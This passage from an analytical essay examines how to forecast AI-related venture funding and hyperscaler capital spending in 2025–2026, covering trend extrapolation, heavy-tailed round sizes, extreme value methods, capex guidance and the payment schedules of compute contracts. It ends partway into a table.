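A forecaster could show a boom by starting at the low point of early 2024 or stagnation by starting at the peak of 2021, and could defend either choice. The actual total falls between the two groups of forecasts.

Changing where the data ends has just as much effect. A line through only the three quarters of 2025 gives $159 billion for the third quarter of 2026, only 7% too low. That accuracy was luck, and not a reason to ignore the record quarter, because the forecast drops to $83 billion with KPMG's April figures for the same three quarters. Adding newer data can also make the forecast worse. In July, after the total had fallen by almost a third, a line through the latest four quarters in KPMG's new edition still rose by 33% a quarter. Its forecast for the third quarter, which had already begun, was $379 billion, more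 than twice the outcome.

The hyperscalers' capex has kept to its trend much better, so trend lines can work where no single transaction dominates.

### Annualising one quarter

Multiplying one quarter's total by four forecasts the year from a single data point. The first quarter's $330.9 billion becomes $1.32 trillion for the year. By the end of September the total had reached $731 billion, so the fourth quarter would need almost $600 billion to match the forecast. Counting OpenAI's round once and multiplying only the rest by four gives $958 billion. Doing the same with the five largest US rounds gives $737 billion, which the actual total had almost reached after three quarters. That figure was too low because it included no further rounds of this kind, and Anthropic raised $65 billion a few weeks later.

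A forecast is safer when it relies on money already in the total, because a slowdown can hardly overturn it. In April, KPMG wrote that software funding, at $225.2 billion, was "on a clear path" to exceeding the annual record of $241.5 billion, set in 2021. The claim rested on one quarter, but it needed only another $16 billion in nine months. KPMG (2026) likewise put the first half at $560.4 billion and compared it with the full-year record of $750.9 billion, also set in 2021. After the third quarter, any fourth quarter above about $20 billion would set a new annual record.

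### Error bands that assume a bell curve

Forecasters usually add a band around the line to show how far the outcome might differ from it. The standard method assumes that the differences between the line and the data follow a bell curve. Before OpenAI's round, the three 2025 totals lay almost exactly on a line, so the 95% band for the next quarter ran only from $124 billion to $154 billion, even after allowing for having just three observations. The outcome was $330.9 billion, more than twice the upper limit. Forecasters can learn very little about large rounds from three calm quarters, since each had only a small chance of containing a very large one.

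More data widens the band, but not enough. In KPMG's April edition, the change in the logarithm of the quarterly total had a standard deviation of 0.22 from the start of 2020 to the end of 2025. The jump in the first quarter of 2026 was 4.2 standard deviations above the average change. If the changes followed a bell curve, a jump that large would occur about once in 65,000 quarters, or 16,000 years. Under the power law with an index of 1.3, a comparable deal would occur about once in 12 years.

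Once the record quarter is in the data, the forecast is $494 billion, and a band of plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of the residuals runs from $254 billion to $959 billion. The outcome, $170.9 billion, fell below that band. The correct calculation also allows for the small sample and for forecasting two quarters ahead, and it gives a 95% band from $30 billion to $8.1 trillion. This band contains the outcome, but it is so wide that it would have contained almost any other.

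This problem doesn't show up in R², which is 0.71 for the four quarters. Taleb argues that least squares loses its theoretical justification under a heavy tail, and that when the variance is infinite, R² should be zero even though any finite sample shows a positive value. His objection applies most directly to a line fitted to dollar amounts. It is weaker for the log-linear fit because taking logarithms makes the variance finite, but large upward errors are still much more common than under a bell curve. Taking logarithms of the amounts also leaves each quarter's leverage unchanged.

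### Why a rising AI share isn't a rising tide

AI companies took almost 83% of the $515.8 billion invested in US startups in the first nine months of 2026, according to PitchBook-NVCA data reported in *AI takes 83% of US venture investment* (Didymus, 2026). OpenAI's round and Anthropic's two came to $217.6 billion, or 42% of the total. Without these three rounds, AI's share drops to about 71%. That is still a large majority, so the wider move of money into AI is real, but two companies account for some 12 percentage points of AI's share.

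AI startups' share of total funding can also rise when funding for every other company stays the same. Suppose AI startups raise $120 billion out of a total of $200 billion, a share of 60%. If one AI laboratory then raises another $122 billion, the share becomes 75%. A forecast that used the new share to predict funding for AI startups in general would depend on that laboratory's next round.

Conor Moore, the head of KPMG's private-company business, argued in KPMG's April edition that the first quarter was arguably the best in quite a while even after allowing for the largest deals. Excluding its ten rounds of $2 billion or more, the quarter raised about $125 billion. Removing only Anthropic's $13 billion and xAI's $10 billion, both listed by KPMG (2025), from the third quarter of 2025 leaves $98 billion. The rest of the market therefore grew by at least 25% in six months, which supports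 Moore, but it hardly changed over the next three months, as noted earlier. The broad market grew much less than the 157% jump in the headline total, and a line through that total could not separate the broad market's growth from the effect of the largest deals.

### Smoothing and trimming

Analysts have several standard methods to stop one observation from dominating a series. The table shows what each method would have predicted for the third quarter of 2026 from the previous four quarters of data, and what the method discards.

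| Repair | Forecast ($ billion) | What it discards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the four quarters | 173 | The timing of large rounds |
| Median of the four quarters | 125 | The size of the record quarter |
| Line with a median slope | 310 | Some of the influence of the last quarter |
| Last quarter, each round capped at $10 billion | 182 | $149 billion of the first quarter |
| Last quarter without its ten largest rounds | 125 | $206 billion of the first quarter |

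The four-quarter average came within about 1% of the outcome, but an average taken in July from KPMG's new figures, with one more quarter of data, gives $203 billion, 19% too high. The average rose in the second quarter and again in the third, to $216 billion, while the quarterly total fell both times. A moving average spreads a large deal over a year but doesn't indicate whether there will be another. OpenAI's round adds $30.5 billion to the average for four quarters. When it drops out in the first quarter of 2027, the average will fall by that amount even if nothing in the market changes.

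A median describes a typical company and does little to predict the total. KPMG's median deal at the "venture growth" stage was $20 million for both the first quarter and the first half of 2026, although the total fell by almost a third from the first quarter to the second. The median for companies at Series D or later dropped from $143 million to $121.7 million over the same period.

A median slope can still be sensitive to one record quarter when the series is short. The method calculates the growth between every pair of quarters and takes the middle value. Four quarters make six pairs, and three of those include the record quarter, so the slope is still 24% a quarter. A longer series reduces the influence of one quarter, but the forecaster again has to choose where to start it.

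Capping, which statisticians call winsorizing, keeps large deals in the total but counts every amount above a limit as equal to that limit. With a cap of $10 billion per round, KPMG's totals become $182 billion in the first quarter and $170 billion in the second. The third quarter stays at $171 billion, if its largest round was no bigger than the $10 billion that CB Insights reported. This series is steady and would have forecast the third quarter well, but it leaves out about $206 billion of the $560 billion raised in the first half. A forecaster who had used it in January to predict the first quarter would have missed by at least as much as the cap removed. Taleb objects to winsorizing because it distorts the mean, on which the total depends. He does recommend checking whether an outlier is real or a clerical error, which for funding rounds also means checking whether a compiler has recorded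 the same money twice.

Totals "excluding megadeals" are also distorted when rounds cross the $100 million threshold. If every deal in the market doubled in size, many rounds below $100 million would become megadeals and leave the series. Under the lognormal matched earlier to CB Insights' data, the total below $100 million would rise by only 38%. Smaller deals would appear to lag the rest of the market, even though every deal had grown by the same proportion. Dropping a fixed number of the largest deals avoids this problem, but the ten largest of 8,464 deals are not quite comparable with the ten largest of 7,579.

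The meaning of "megadeal" also varies between releases from the same publisher. KPMG counted ten megadeals of $1 billion or more in the third quarter of 2025, and its April 2026 release counted ten over $2 billion. If an analyst subtracts each release's megadeals from its total, part of the change in the remainder comes from the different cutoffs.

Analysts who remove the largest deals get a steadier series, whatever cutoff they choose, because they have taken out the part that is hard to predict. That series is useful for forecasting ordinary deals, but a forecast of the full total must also include an estimate for large rounds, which depends on how often they occur and how large they can be.

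## Estimating the chance of a record round

Forecasting the full venture total requires an estimate of the chance that a quarter will contain another round like OpenAI's. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with rare, extreme events. Engineers use it to decide how high to build flood defences, which must allow for floods larger than any on record.

A rough estimate doesn't need a model of the tail. *Evaluating Probabilities Without Model Risk* (del Castillo and Puig, 2025) starts from the standard result that a new observation has about a 1/(n + 1) chance of beating the largest of n earlier ones. This holds for any distribution, as long as the observations are independent and the distribution doesn't change. OpenAI's $122 billion round is the largest in the 27 quarters since the start of 2020, so the next quarter would have a 1 in 28 chance of beating it, or 3.6%.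 Someone who thinks that only the first three quarters of 2026 resemble the next one would put the chance at 1 in 4.

Del Castillo and Puig also give a limit for sizes beyond the record. The chance that a new observation exceeds x is at most the largest value so far divided by n × x, where n is the number of observations. Crunchbase counted 57 companies with billion-dollar rounds in the first three quarters of 2026. If each raised one such round, the chance that the next billion-dollar round exceeds $200 billion is at most 1.1%. However, the limit holds at the record in only 63% of samples, and a forecaster who wants 95% has to triple it. The limit also requires a finite mean. If the tail index were 0.65, as estimated from the five largest US rounds of the first quarter, the mean would be infinite and the true chance would be 3.2%.

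### Block maxima and peaks over a threshold

Extreme value theory has two main methods. The older one, block maxima, divides time into equal periods and keeps only the largest observation M from each. If M settles into a stable distribution as the periods get longer, after suitable rescaling, that distribution has to be the generalized extreme value distribution:

P(M ≤ x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/s]^(−1/ξ))

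Here μ sets the typical size of a maximum, s sets the spread and ξ is the shape parameter.

Peaks over threshold keeps every observation above a chosen size u. It models how many there are and how large they are separately. The number per quarter follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, which describes events that occur independently at a constant average rate. The amount y by which each one passes the threshold follows the generalized Pareto distribution:

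P(X > u + y | X > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ is in dollars, and ξ is the same shape parameter as in the first formula. For a heavy tail, ξ is 1/α, so a tail index of 1.3 gives a shape of 0.77. The mean is infinite when ξ is 1 or more. A shape of zero gives a thinner, exponential tail, and a negative shape means that sizes have a fixed maximum. The tail is a pure power law when σ equals ξ × u.

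Multiplying the rate by the second formula gives the expected number of rounds above x in a quarter:

Λ(x) = λ × [1 + ξ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ)

P(at least one round above x) = 1 − e^(−Λ(x))

The chance of no round above x is e^(−Λ(x)), which is also the chance that the quarter's largest round is x or less. This has the same form as the first formula, so the two methods describe the same tail but use different data.

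The tail of a distribution approaches the generalized Pareto form only as the threshold rises, and convergence can be slow. The lognormal matched earlier to CB Insights' data has a limiting shape parameter of zero, but at $1 billion it falls off as fast as a power law with an index of about 1.7, and at $50 billion as fast as one with an index of 2.7. A fit to rounds just above $1 billion would therefore overstate the chance of a $50 billion round.

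### How much data each method uses

The largest rounds of the five quarters from July 2025 to September 2026 were $13 billion, $15 billion, $122 billion, $65 billion and $5 billion. S&P Global (2025) and KPMG attribute the first two to Anthropic, and the last figure is from Crunchbase. Block maxima would require estimating three parameters from these five numbers. It would also discard the rounds that Anthropic, xAI and Waymo raised in the first quarter of 2026, although each was larger than the biggest round in three of the five quarters. Peaks over threshold, with the threshold set at $1 billion, has 57 observations from 2026 alone.

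Pisarenko and Sornette prefer thresholds for the same reason in *Characterization of the Frequency of Extreme Events by the Generalized Pareto Distribution*, a study of earthquake energies. But *On the block maxima method in extreme value theory* (2013) finds that block maxima always gives the lower variance in large samples, and usually the lower total error. Bücher and Zhou (2018) conclude in *A horse racing between the block maxima method and the peak-over-threshold approach* that the better method depends on the distribution that produced the data.

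These results are little help with funding rounds. The lower variance applies when the number of blocks equals the number of exceedances, but the venture market has about 19 exceedances for each quarterly block. Bücher and Zhou also compare only shape parameters between −0.5 and 0.5. For a heavy tail, that means a tail index above 2, which is a thinner tail than most estimates for venture capital. *A hybrid-Hill estimator enabled by heavy-tailed block maxima* (2025) proposes a compromise that applies the Hill estimator to the largest 25% of the block maxima. With the 27 quarters since the start of 2020, that would leave about seven observations.

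Even peaks over threshold needs a lot of data to estimate the shape. With N exceedances, the standard error of ξ is approximately

(1 + ξ) / √N

If the true index is 1.3, the generalized Pareto estimate of the shape parameter has a standard error of 0.23 with 57 rounds. The Hill estimator's standard error would be 0.10, because it assumes a pure power law and so doesn't have to estimate the scale σ. To rule out an infinite mean in that case, a forecaster would typically need about 225 exceedances with the generalized Pareto distribution, or about 70 with the Hill estimator.

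### The chance of a $50 billion round

Crunchbase counted 14, 16 and 27 rounds above $1 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, an average of 19 a quarter. If their sizes follow a pure power law with exponent α, a share 50^(−α) of them exceeds $50 billion. With α at 1.3, that share is 0.62%, or 0.118 rounds a quarter. The chance of at least one such round in a quarter is then 1 − e^(−0.118), or 11%. The table repeats the calculation for other exponents and for the lowest and highest of the three counts.

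| Billion-dollar rounds in a quarter | α = 1.3 | α = 1 | α = 0.65 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | 8% | 24% | 67% |
| 19 | 11% | 32% | 78% |
| 27 | 15% | 42% | 88% |

Nearly doubling the number of rounds raises the chance less than moving from one exponent to the next does. The exponent matters even more for the chance of a record round, one larger than OpenAI's. With 19 rounds a quarter, that chance is 3.6%, 14% or 57%, depending on the exponent.

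The expected number of $50 billion rounds is proportional to the count but depends exponentially on α. A count of 57 has a standard error of about 13%. The α of 1.3 estimated from those 57 rounds has a standard error of 0.17, enough to roughly double or halve the expected number. More data would shrink both errors, but with a pure power law the exponent would still contribute about five times as much uncertainty as the count.

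There were two such rounds in the three quarters, OpenAI's $122 billion and Anthropic's $65 billion. The expected number was 0.35 with α at 1.3, 1.1 with α at 1 and 4.5 with α at 0.65. The probability of two or more was about 5% with α at 1.3 and 32% with α at 1. The expected number is two when α is 0.86, but two events are very weak evidence for that value. A forecaster who gave the three exponents equal weight would put the chance of at least one such round in a quarter at 40%.

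KPMG's reports on the first and second quarters name 32 rounds of $1 billion or more, so a distribution can be fitted directly to their sizes. A pure power law has an index of 0.87, with a standard error of 0.15. A generalized Pareto distribution has a scale of $0.62 billion and a shape of about 1.7, equivalent to an index of about 0.6. The standard error of the shape is 0.48, so a 95% interval for the index runs from about 0.4 to 1.3. A likelihood ratio test does not clearly favor either curve (p is about 0.13), but with 19 rounds a quarter, the power law gives a 46% chance of a $50 billion round and the generalized Pareto distribution gives about 66%.

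The list is incomplete, which makes the tail look too heavy. KPMG counted nine billion-dollar deals in the Americas in the second quarter but named only five, presumably leaving out smaller ones. Adding the missing deals as four rounds of $1.2 billion each raises the power-law index from 0.87 to 0.97. The count also varies by source, with KPMG naming 19 rounds in the first quarter, five more than Crunchbase counted.

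Pisarenko and Sornette had the same difficulty with far more data. In a sample of 4,985 earthquakes, the largest departed from the generalized Pareto distribution, but there were at most 15 to 20 of these, too few to choose among the four curves that seismologists had proposed for the far tail.

### What an upper limit changes

An index below 1 implies an infinite average round, which is impossible because investors have limited money, but the limit this puts on round size is hard to estimate. According to KPMG, venture funds worldwide raised $98.8 billion in the first half of 2026, while companies raised $560.4 billion. A limit based on venture funds' own fundraising would have ruled out OpenAI's round, which got most of its money from corporations and SoftBank. SpaceX's listing raised $85.7 billion from the stock market. The limit also changes over time, partly because it depends on the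 hyperscalers' cash flow.

*On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) proposes a way to estimate the mean of a heavy-tailed quantity with a remote upper limit. Taleb and Cirillo call the result the shadow mean because it isn't visible in the data. Strictly, a bounded quantity has a negative shape parameter, but observations far below the limit look like draws from an unbounded heavy tail. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) makes the same point about epidemics, whose death tolls can't exceed the world's population.

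The method has four steps.

1. Choose a lower bound L and an upper limit H.
2. Replace each size Y with a stretched size, Z = L − H × ln[(H − Y)/(H − L)]. This barely changes small values but sends H itself to infinity.
3. Fit the generalized Pareto distribution to the stretched sizes.
4. Convert the result back into the mean of the original sizes.

For rounds above a threshold equal to L, the last step gives

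mean = L + (H − L) × e^k × k^α × Γ(1 − α, k), with k = ασ/H

where Γ is the upper incomplete gamma function, which standard statistical software can calculate.

With a limit of $500 billion and a threshold of $1 billion, stretching turns a $50 billion round into $52.7 billion, a $122 billion round into $140 billion and a $400 billion round into $805 billion. If α is 1, the limit lowers the chance of a $50 billion round in a quarter only from 32% to 30%, but it halves the expected number of rounds above $400 billion.

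The next table gives the shadow mean of a billion-dollar round, in billions of dollars, if the stretched sizes follow a pure power law.

| Largest possible round | α = 1.3 | α = 1 | α = 0.65 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $250 billion | 3.5 | 5.9 | 15.7 |
| $500 billion | 3.7 | 6.6 | 20.6 |
| $1 trillion | 3.8 | 7.3 | 26.7 |
| No limit | 4.3 | infinite | infinite |

A limit on round size keeps the shadow mean finite, but the estimate is still imprecise because it depends heavily on the exponent α. With α at 1.3, the choice of limit hardly matters. With α at 0.65, raising the limit from $250 billion to $1 trillion increases the mean by 70%. Changing α from 1.3 to 0.65 under a $500 billion limit has a larger effect, multiplying the mean by more than five. At 19 rounds a quarter, the expected total from billion-dollar rounds is then $70 billion, $126 billion or $391 billion, depending on α.

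The mean also depends on how the forecaster imposes the limit. With α at 0.65 and a limit of $500 billion, the mean is $14.8 billion under truncation, which deletes everything above the limit and rescales the rest, $20.6 billion under the smooth version, and $23.3 billion if every larger round counts as exactly $500 billion. Taleb and Cirillo object to a hard cut-off because it allows many possible rounds just below the limit and none above it. They also write that truncation gives a higher mean than their method, particularly when α is below 1, but it gives a lower one when the exponent is held fixed, as it is here.

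The spread is harder to estimate than the mean. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) applied the method to war deaths and found a shadow standard deviation about three times that of the sample. The paper recommends measures such as the mean absolute deviation, because the standard deviation becomes unreliable over such a wide range. A war can't kill more people than are alive, but the upper limit for a funding round, H, is a judgement, so the forecast should show the results for several values of H.

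### Repeat issuers, rising valuations and rivals

The Poisson model assumes that rounds arrive independently at a constant rate, and both methods in their basic form assume that round sizes come from one unchanging distribution. The counts alone cast mild doubt on the constant rate, because counts at least as uneven as 14, 16 and 27 would occur only about 8% of the time if the rate were constant.

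The sizes of the rounds give a stronger reason to doubt that one value of α fits both quarters. With α at 0.65, the chance that none of the third quarter's 27 rounds would exceed $5 billion was about 1 in 120,000. With α at 1.3, that chance was 2.9%, but the chance that at least one of the first quarter's 14 rounds would reach $122 billion was only 2.7%.

Three companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, raised four of the 32 rounds that KPMG named in the first half. Without those four, the power-law index rises from 0.87 to 1.32, with a standard error of 0.25. Removing large observations always raises the estimate, as the earlier fit to five rounds showed, so 1.32 is probably too high. But there is a reason besides size to exclude these companies, since xAI and Anthropic have left the venture market and OpenAI has filed to list. A forecaster who keeps their rounds in the sample assumes that other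 companies will take their place.

Some newer companies might raise a record round. Project Prometheus, an AI company working on manufacturing, raised $6.2 billion in late 2025 and $12 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to KPMG. In the third quarter, eight companies raised $3 billion or more, and five of them were less than about four years old, according to an International Business Times report based on Crunchbase data. So far these newcomers' rounds have been far smaller than $50 billion.

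Valuations also rose quickly. Anthropic raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and $65 billion at $965 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Each round was about 7% of the valuation, so almost all the growth in round size came from the higher valuation. Rising valuations also push more rounds over a fixed threshold. With α at 1.3, if every round grew by 20%, the number above $1 billion would grow by about 27%. In a pure power law, the distribution of sizes above the threshold would stay the same, so only the count would change.

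Competing laboratories may also raise money in response to one another. Scott Burger, a partner at KPMG, wrote after the first quarter that the AI arms race was "upon us in full force". Another KPMG partner, Shivani Sopory, said some investors were putting in more money partly to avoid diluting their stakes. When a company sells new shares, existing investors own a smaller share of it unless they buy some too, so investors in one round have a reason to invest in the next. But one laboratory's round could also make it harder for a rival to raise money, since an investor who has just put $30 billion into one has less for the other.

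Statisticians measure such clustering with the extremal index, θ, which lies between 0 and 1. When θ is 1, extremes occur separately, and when it is 0.5, they come in clusters of two on average. If α is 1, the expected number of rounds above $50 billion in a quarter is 0.38 for any θ. But the chance of at least one falls from 32% when θ is 1 to 17% when θ is 0.5, because large rounds arrive together in fewer quarters. Clustering therefore makes quarters without such a round more common and record quarters larger.

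Bücher and Zhou show that block maxima can estimate how often a quarter's largest round will pass a given size without a separate estimate of θ. Peaks over threshold is better for the chance that any one round will pass that size, though clustering makes its estimates less precise. Bücher and Zhou's argument assumes that the largest values of successive blocks are far apart in time and nearly independent. That is doubtful for funding rounds, because Anthropic raised the largest round in three of four quarters.

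### Letting the rate and the scale change

A forecaster can drop the assumption of stability by letting the parameters change with time. A common choice is to let the logarithms of the rate and the scale follow straight lines:

λ(t) = exp(a + bt)

σ(t) = exp(c + dt)

The logarithm keeps both parameters positive. Forecasters usually hold the shape ξ constant because it is the hardest parameter to estimate. This version has five parameters, compared with three (λ, σ and ξ) in the constant model.

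Fitting only the changing rate to the quarterly counts of 14, 16 and 27 gives growth of 42% a quarter, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 97%. The model predicts about 37 rounds of at least $1 billion in the fourth quarter. With α at 1.3, the chance of a $50 billion round rises from 11% under the constant model to 20%. The extra parameter widens the error: the 95% interval for the fourth-quarter rate runs from 19 to 69, compared with about 14 to 25 for the constant model's average of 19. Three counts also leave only one spare observation to test a model with two parameters, so the fit can't show whether the growth will last.

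A trend in the scale would be even less reliable. The average billion-dollar round fell from more than $14 billion in the first quarter to about $2 billion in the third, so a trend fitted to averages would shrink future rounds to almost nothing. Nearly all of that fall came from a few very large rounds, and the typical size barely moved. The median of the rounds that KPMG named was $2.0 billion in the first quarter and $2.1 billion in the second. The published totals imply that Crunchbase's median for the third quarter was no more than about $2 billion.

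Time is a poor explanation for any of these changes, so a forecaster can replace t with something that plausibly drives them. The scale could depend on the company's valuation, for example. If a company raised 7% of its value, it would raise about $21 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, and it would need a valuation of more than $700 billion to raise $50 billion. This approach moves some of the uncertainty into a forecast of the valuation, but a valuation is easier to check than a fitted trend in σ.

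Bücher and Zhou mention the simpler option of using only a period when conditions were roughly stable. In the venture market that might mean 2026 alone, or even the third quarter alone. With 27 rounds instead of 57, the standard error of the shape parameter grows by about 45%, and none of those 27 rounds exceeded $5 billion. Estimating the chance of a $50 billion round would then require extending the curve to ten times the largest observation.

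## Spending on data centres and chips

Hyperscaler capex depends on even fewer companies than venture funding does, but no single decision has made it jump the way OpenAI's round made venture funding jump. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), 22% more than in the second quarter and 84% more than a year earlier. Amazon spent $78.7 billion, Alphabet $51.4 billion, Microsoft $45.2 billion and Meta $34.9 billion. By the same calculation that made the record venture quarter equivalent to six or seven equal deals, this quarter was equivalent to fewer than four equal spenders.

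Fitzgerald's growth rates imply capex of roughly $133 billion in the first quarter and $172 billion in the second. Capex therefore grew by about 29% in the second quarter and 22% in the third, while KPMG's venture total fell by 31% and then 25%. Capex is somewhat uneven too. Amazon's spending rose 44% in the third quarter, accounting for about $24 billion of that quarter's $38 billion increase.

US national accounts show a similar steadiness. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) found that investment in computers, related equipment and software grew at annualised rates of 36%, 20% and 5% in the first three quarters of 2025, or about 8%, 5% and 1% from one quarter to the next. The category includes much that is unrelated to AI, and they warn that official statistics can't isolate the AI part.

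### One decision, many quarters

A venture round enters the total once, but a company pays for a data centre as builders finish each stage and suppliers deliver the equipment. Suppose a company approves projects worth D in each quarter and pays for each project in equal parts over k quarters. Its spending in quarter t is

S(t) = [D(t) + D(t−1) + … + D(t−k+1)] / k

and the change from the previous quarter is

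S(t) − S(t−1) = [D(t) − D(t−k)] / k

With k at eight quarters, a decision to spend an extra $122 billion adds about $15 billion a quarter for two years, or 7% of what the four companies spent in the third quarter. OpenAI's round, which was the same size, added 58% to a single quarter's venture total. Under the formula, the near future is also easier to forecast, because the company has already made seven-eighths of the decisions behind next quarter's spending.

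Actual payments are less even than this. About 65% of Alphabet's third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, and 35% to data centres. Servers can arrive in bulk, so one large delivery can noticeably raise a quarter's spending, as may have happened at Amazon.

The companies also give investors guidance, a forecast of their own capex for the year, and update it each quarter. Fitzgerald collected the 2026 guidance, shown here in billions of dollars.

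| Company | January | July | October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140+ (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640+ | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Microsoft's cut in October was the only reduction. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, pointed to delays in capacity due from other companies and said that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

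Subtracting spending to date from guidance gives a strange forecast for the fourth quarter. The four companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, which leaves $205 billion to $225 billion and hardly any growth. Alphabet's guidance implies $63 billion to $73 billion for the quarter, Meta's implies $49 billion to $59 billion, and Microsoft expects more than $50 billion. That would leave only about $43 billion for Amazon, a little over half of what it spent in the third quarter.

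The likely explanation is that Amazon's guidance covers cash capex, while Fitzgerald's quarterly figure for Amazon appears to include finance leases, long-term rentals that companies account for much like purchases. If Amazon's fourth-quarter spending, including these leases, only matches its third, the four companies' total for the year will be about $765 billion.

### Comparing the forecasts for 2026

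Forecasts of 2026 spending ranged from about $600 billion to over $1 trillion, mostly because they covered different things. *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026*, a December 2025 post on the IEEE Communications Society's blog, put the prevailing forecast at more than $600 billion for five companies, including Oracle. That would be 36% more than in 2025, and about three-quarters of it would be for AI.

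Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs and progress, extended a trend instead. Its *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* found that the same five companies had increased capex by 70% a year since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. At that rate, they would spend $770 billion in 2026, though Epoch AI noted that companies and analysts both expected slower growth. Because companies define capex differently, Epoch AI built its own series from their regulatory filings, adding new finance leases to cash spending.

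The table converts these forecasts to the four companies in Fitzgerald's tally. It subtracts $50 billion for Oracle where necessary, which is an assumption.

| Forecast | As published ($ billion) | Four companies ($ billion) | Against October guidance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prevailing forecast, December 2025 | 600+ | 550+ | −25% |
| Company guidance, January 2026 | 640+ | 640+ | −12% |
| Epoch AI's trend, February 2026 | 770 | 720 | −1% |

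The last column uses the midpoint of October's guidance, $730 billion. Epoch AI's measure includes finance leases, so the $765 billion estimate may be the fairer comparison. Against that estimate, the trend forecast was about 6% too low. All three forecasts were too low on either basis, and the trend came closest.

Two other forecasts can't be converted this way. The research firm Dell'Oro counts data-centre capex by every kind of buyer, including spending unrelated to AI. According to Network World's *Hyperscaler backlogs show growing demand for AI infrastructure* (2026), Dell'Oro's total grew 57% in 2025 to $726 billion, and the firm expected growth of more than 50% in 2026, which would take the total past $1 trillion. A year earlier, it had not expected the total to reach that level until 2029. From the 2024 total of about $460 billion, the older forecast implied growth of roughly 17%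 to 21% a year, about a third of the 2025 rate.

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate of about $765 billion for 2026, which counts only AI-related capex but includes companies other than the hyperscalers. If three-quarters of the four companies' guidance is for AI, they account for about $550 billion of that, and other companies would have to spend over $200 billion. Goldman's estimate is therefore close to Epoch AI's $770 billion only by coincidence, and neither number confirms the other.

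### Why the trend held

Extrapolating the trend worked much better for capex than for venture funding, where a line through four quarters missed by 189%. According to Fitzgerald's figures, the four companies' capex was about $114 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Growth of 70% would have taken it to $194 billion a year later, 8% below the actual figure. This test slightly favours the trend, because Epoch AI estimated the 70% using data up to the end of 2025.

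The trend held partly because payments were spread over time. Suppliers also could not keep up with orders, so spending depended on how fast they could expand rather than on buyers' sentiment in a particular quarter. Forecasters who expected a slowdown were predicting a change that had not yet shown up in the data. They may have had good economic reasons, but spending on projects already under construction is hard to slow within a year.

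Higher prices also contributed to the growth in spending. Microsoft attributed about $25 billion (13%) of some $190 billion in annual capex to more expensive components, chiefly memory chips, according to a news article quoted in a reader comment on IEEE ComSoc's post. Even an accurate spending forecast could therefore give a wrong estimate of how many chips companies would install.

One year of accurate forecasts doesn't establish that extrapolation is reliable. Nvidia's AI sales jumped in 2023 before settling into growth of about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A line fitted to the years before that jump would have missed it. Extrapolation works while the forces behind a trend continue, but it can't predict when they will stop.

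### Turning a contract into a forecast

AI laboratories rent most of their computing capacity under contracts that run for years. Headlines give the full value of a contract, but to forecast spending in a particular year, forecasters need the payment schedule, the chance that the contract goes ahead, and the likely delay.

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory agrees to pay a cloud company $48 billion in eight equal quarterly payments that begin when the capacity arrives, which is scheduled for the first quarter of 2027. A forecaster gives the contract a 90% chance of going ahead. If it does, there is a 60% chance that the capacity arrives on time, a 30% chance that it is one quarter late and a 10% chance that it is two quarters late.

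The expected payment is $6 billion × 0.9 × 0.6, or about $3.2 billion, in the first quarter of 2027. It rises to $6 billion × 0.9 × 0.9, or about $4.9 billion, in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in each quarter after that.

| Year | Scheduled ($ billion) | Expected ($ billion) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 24.0 | 18.9 |
| 2028 | 24.0 | 21.6 |
| 2029 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Total | 48.0 | 43.2 |

The 2027 forecast is 21% below the schedule, and possible delays account for slightly more of the shortfall than possible cancellation. A delay greatly affects the forecast for a single year but doesn't change the total across all years.

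A forecast should include the spread of possible outcomes as well as the expected value. Suppose the laboratory has signed ten such contracts. Their expected total is $432 billion whether or not they depend on one another. The standard deviation from cancellations would be about $46 billion if each contract could fail for its own reasons, but $144 billion if they would all fail together, perhaps because the laboratory ran out of money. Contracts signed by one laboratory are probably closer to the second case.

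A laboratory's payments also can't be added to capex, because of the double counting described earlier. Capex comes first because the cloud company buys the equipment before it collects any rent.

### Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic's listing documents describe such contracts in unusual detail, but press reports gave widely different totals. In September, KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* carried a Reuters report, based on a confidential draft, that deals with six partners came to at least $518 billion. When Anthropic published its S-1, the registration document for a US listing, on 26 October, three Fortune articles gave three different totals.

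- Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, counted $417 billion of signed deals plus $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity starting between 2028 and 2031.
- Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted $630 billion across seven service agreements and equipment leases, of which about 70% was non-cancellable.
- Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, or as much as $750 billion with chip leases.

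A week later, Anthropic's first amendment put the total at $895.4 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The minimum owed to Google rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the same week. The amendment of 10 November raised the total again, to $900.9 billion. The October and November counts probably differ mostly because they included different things, so plotting them as a growing series would be a mistake.

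EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the payment schedule in the latest amendment, from which the yearly averages follow.

| Period | Due ($ billion) | Average per year ($ billion) |
| --- | --- | --- |
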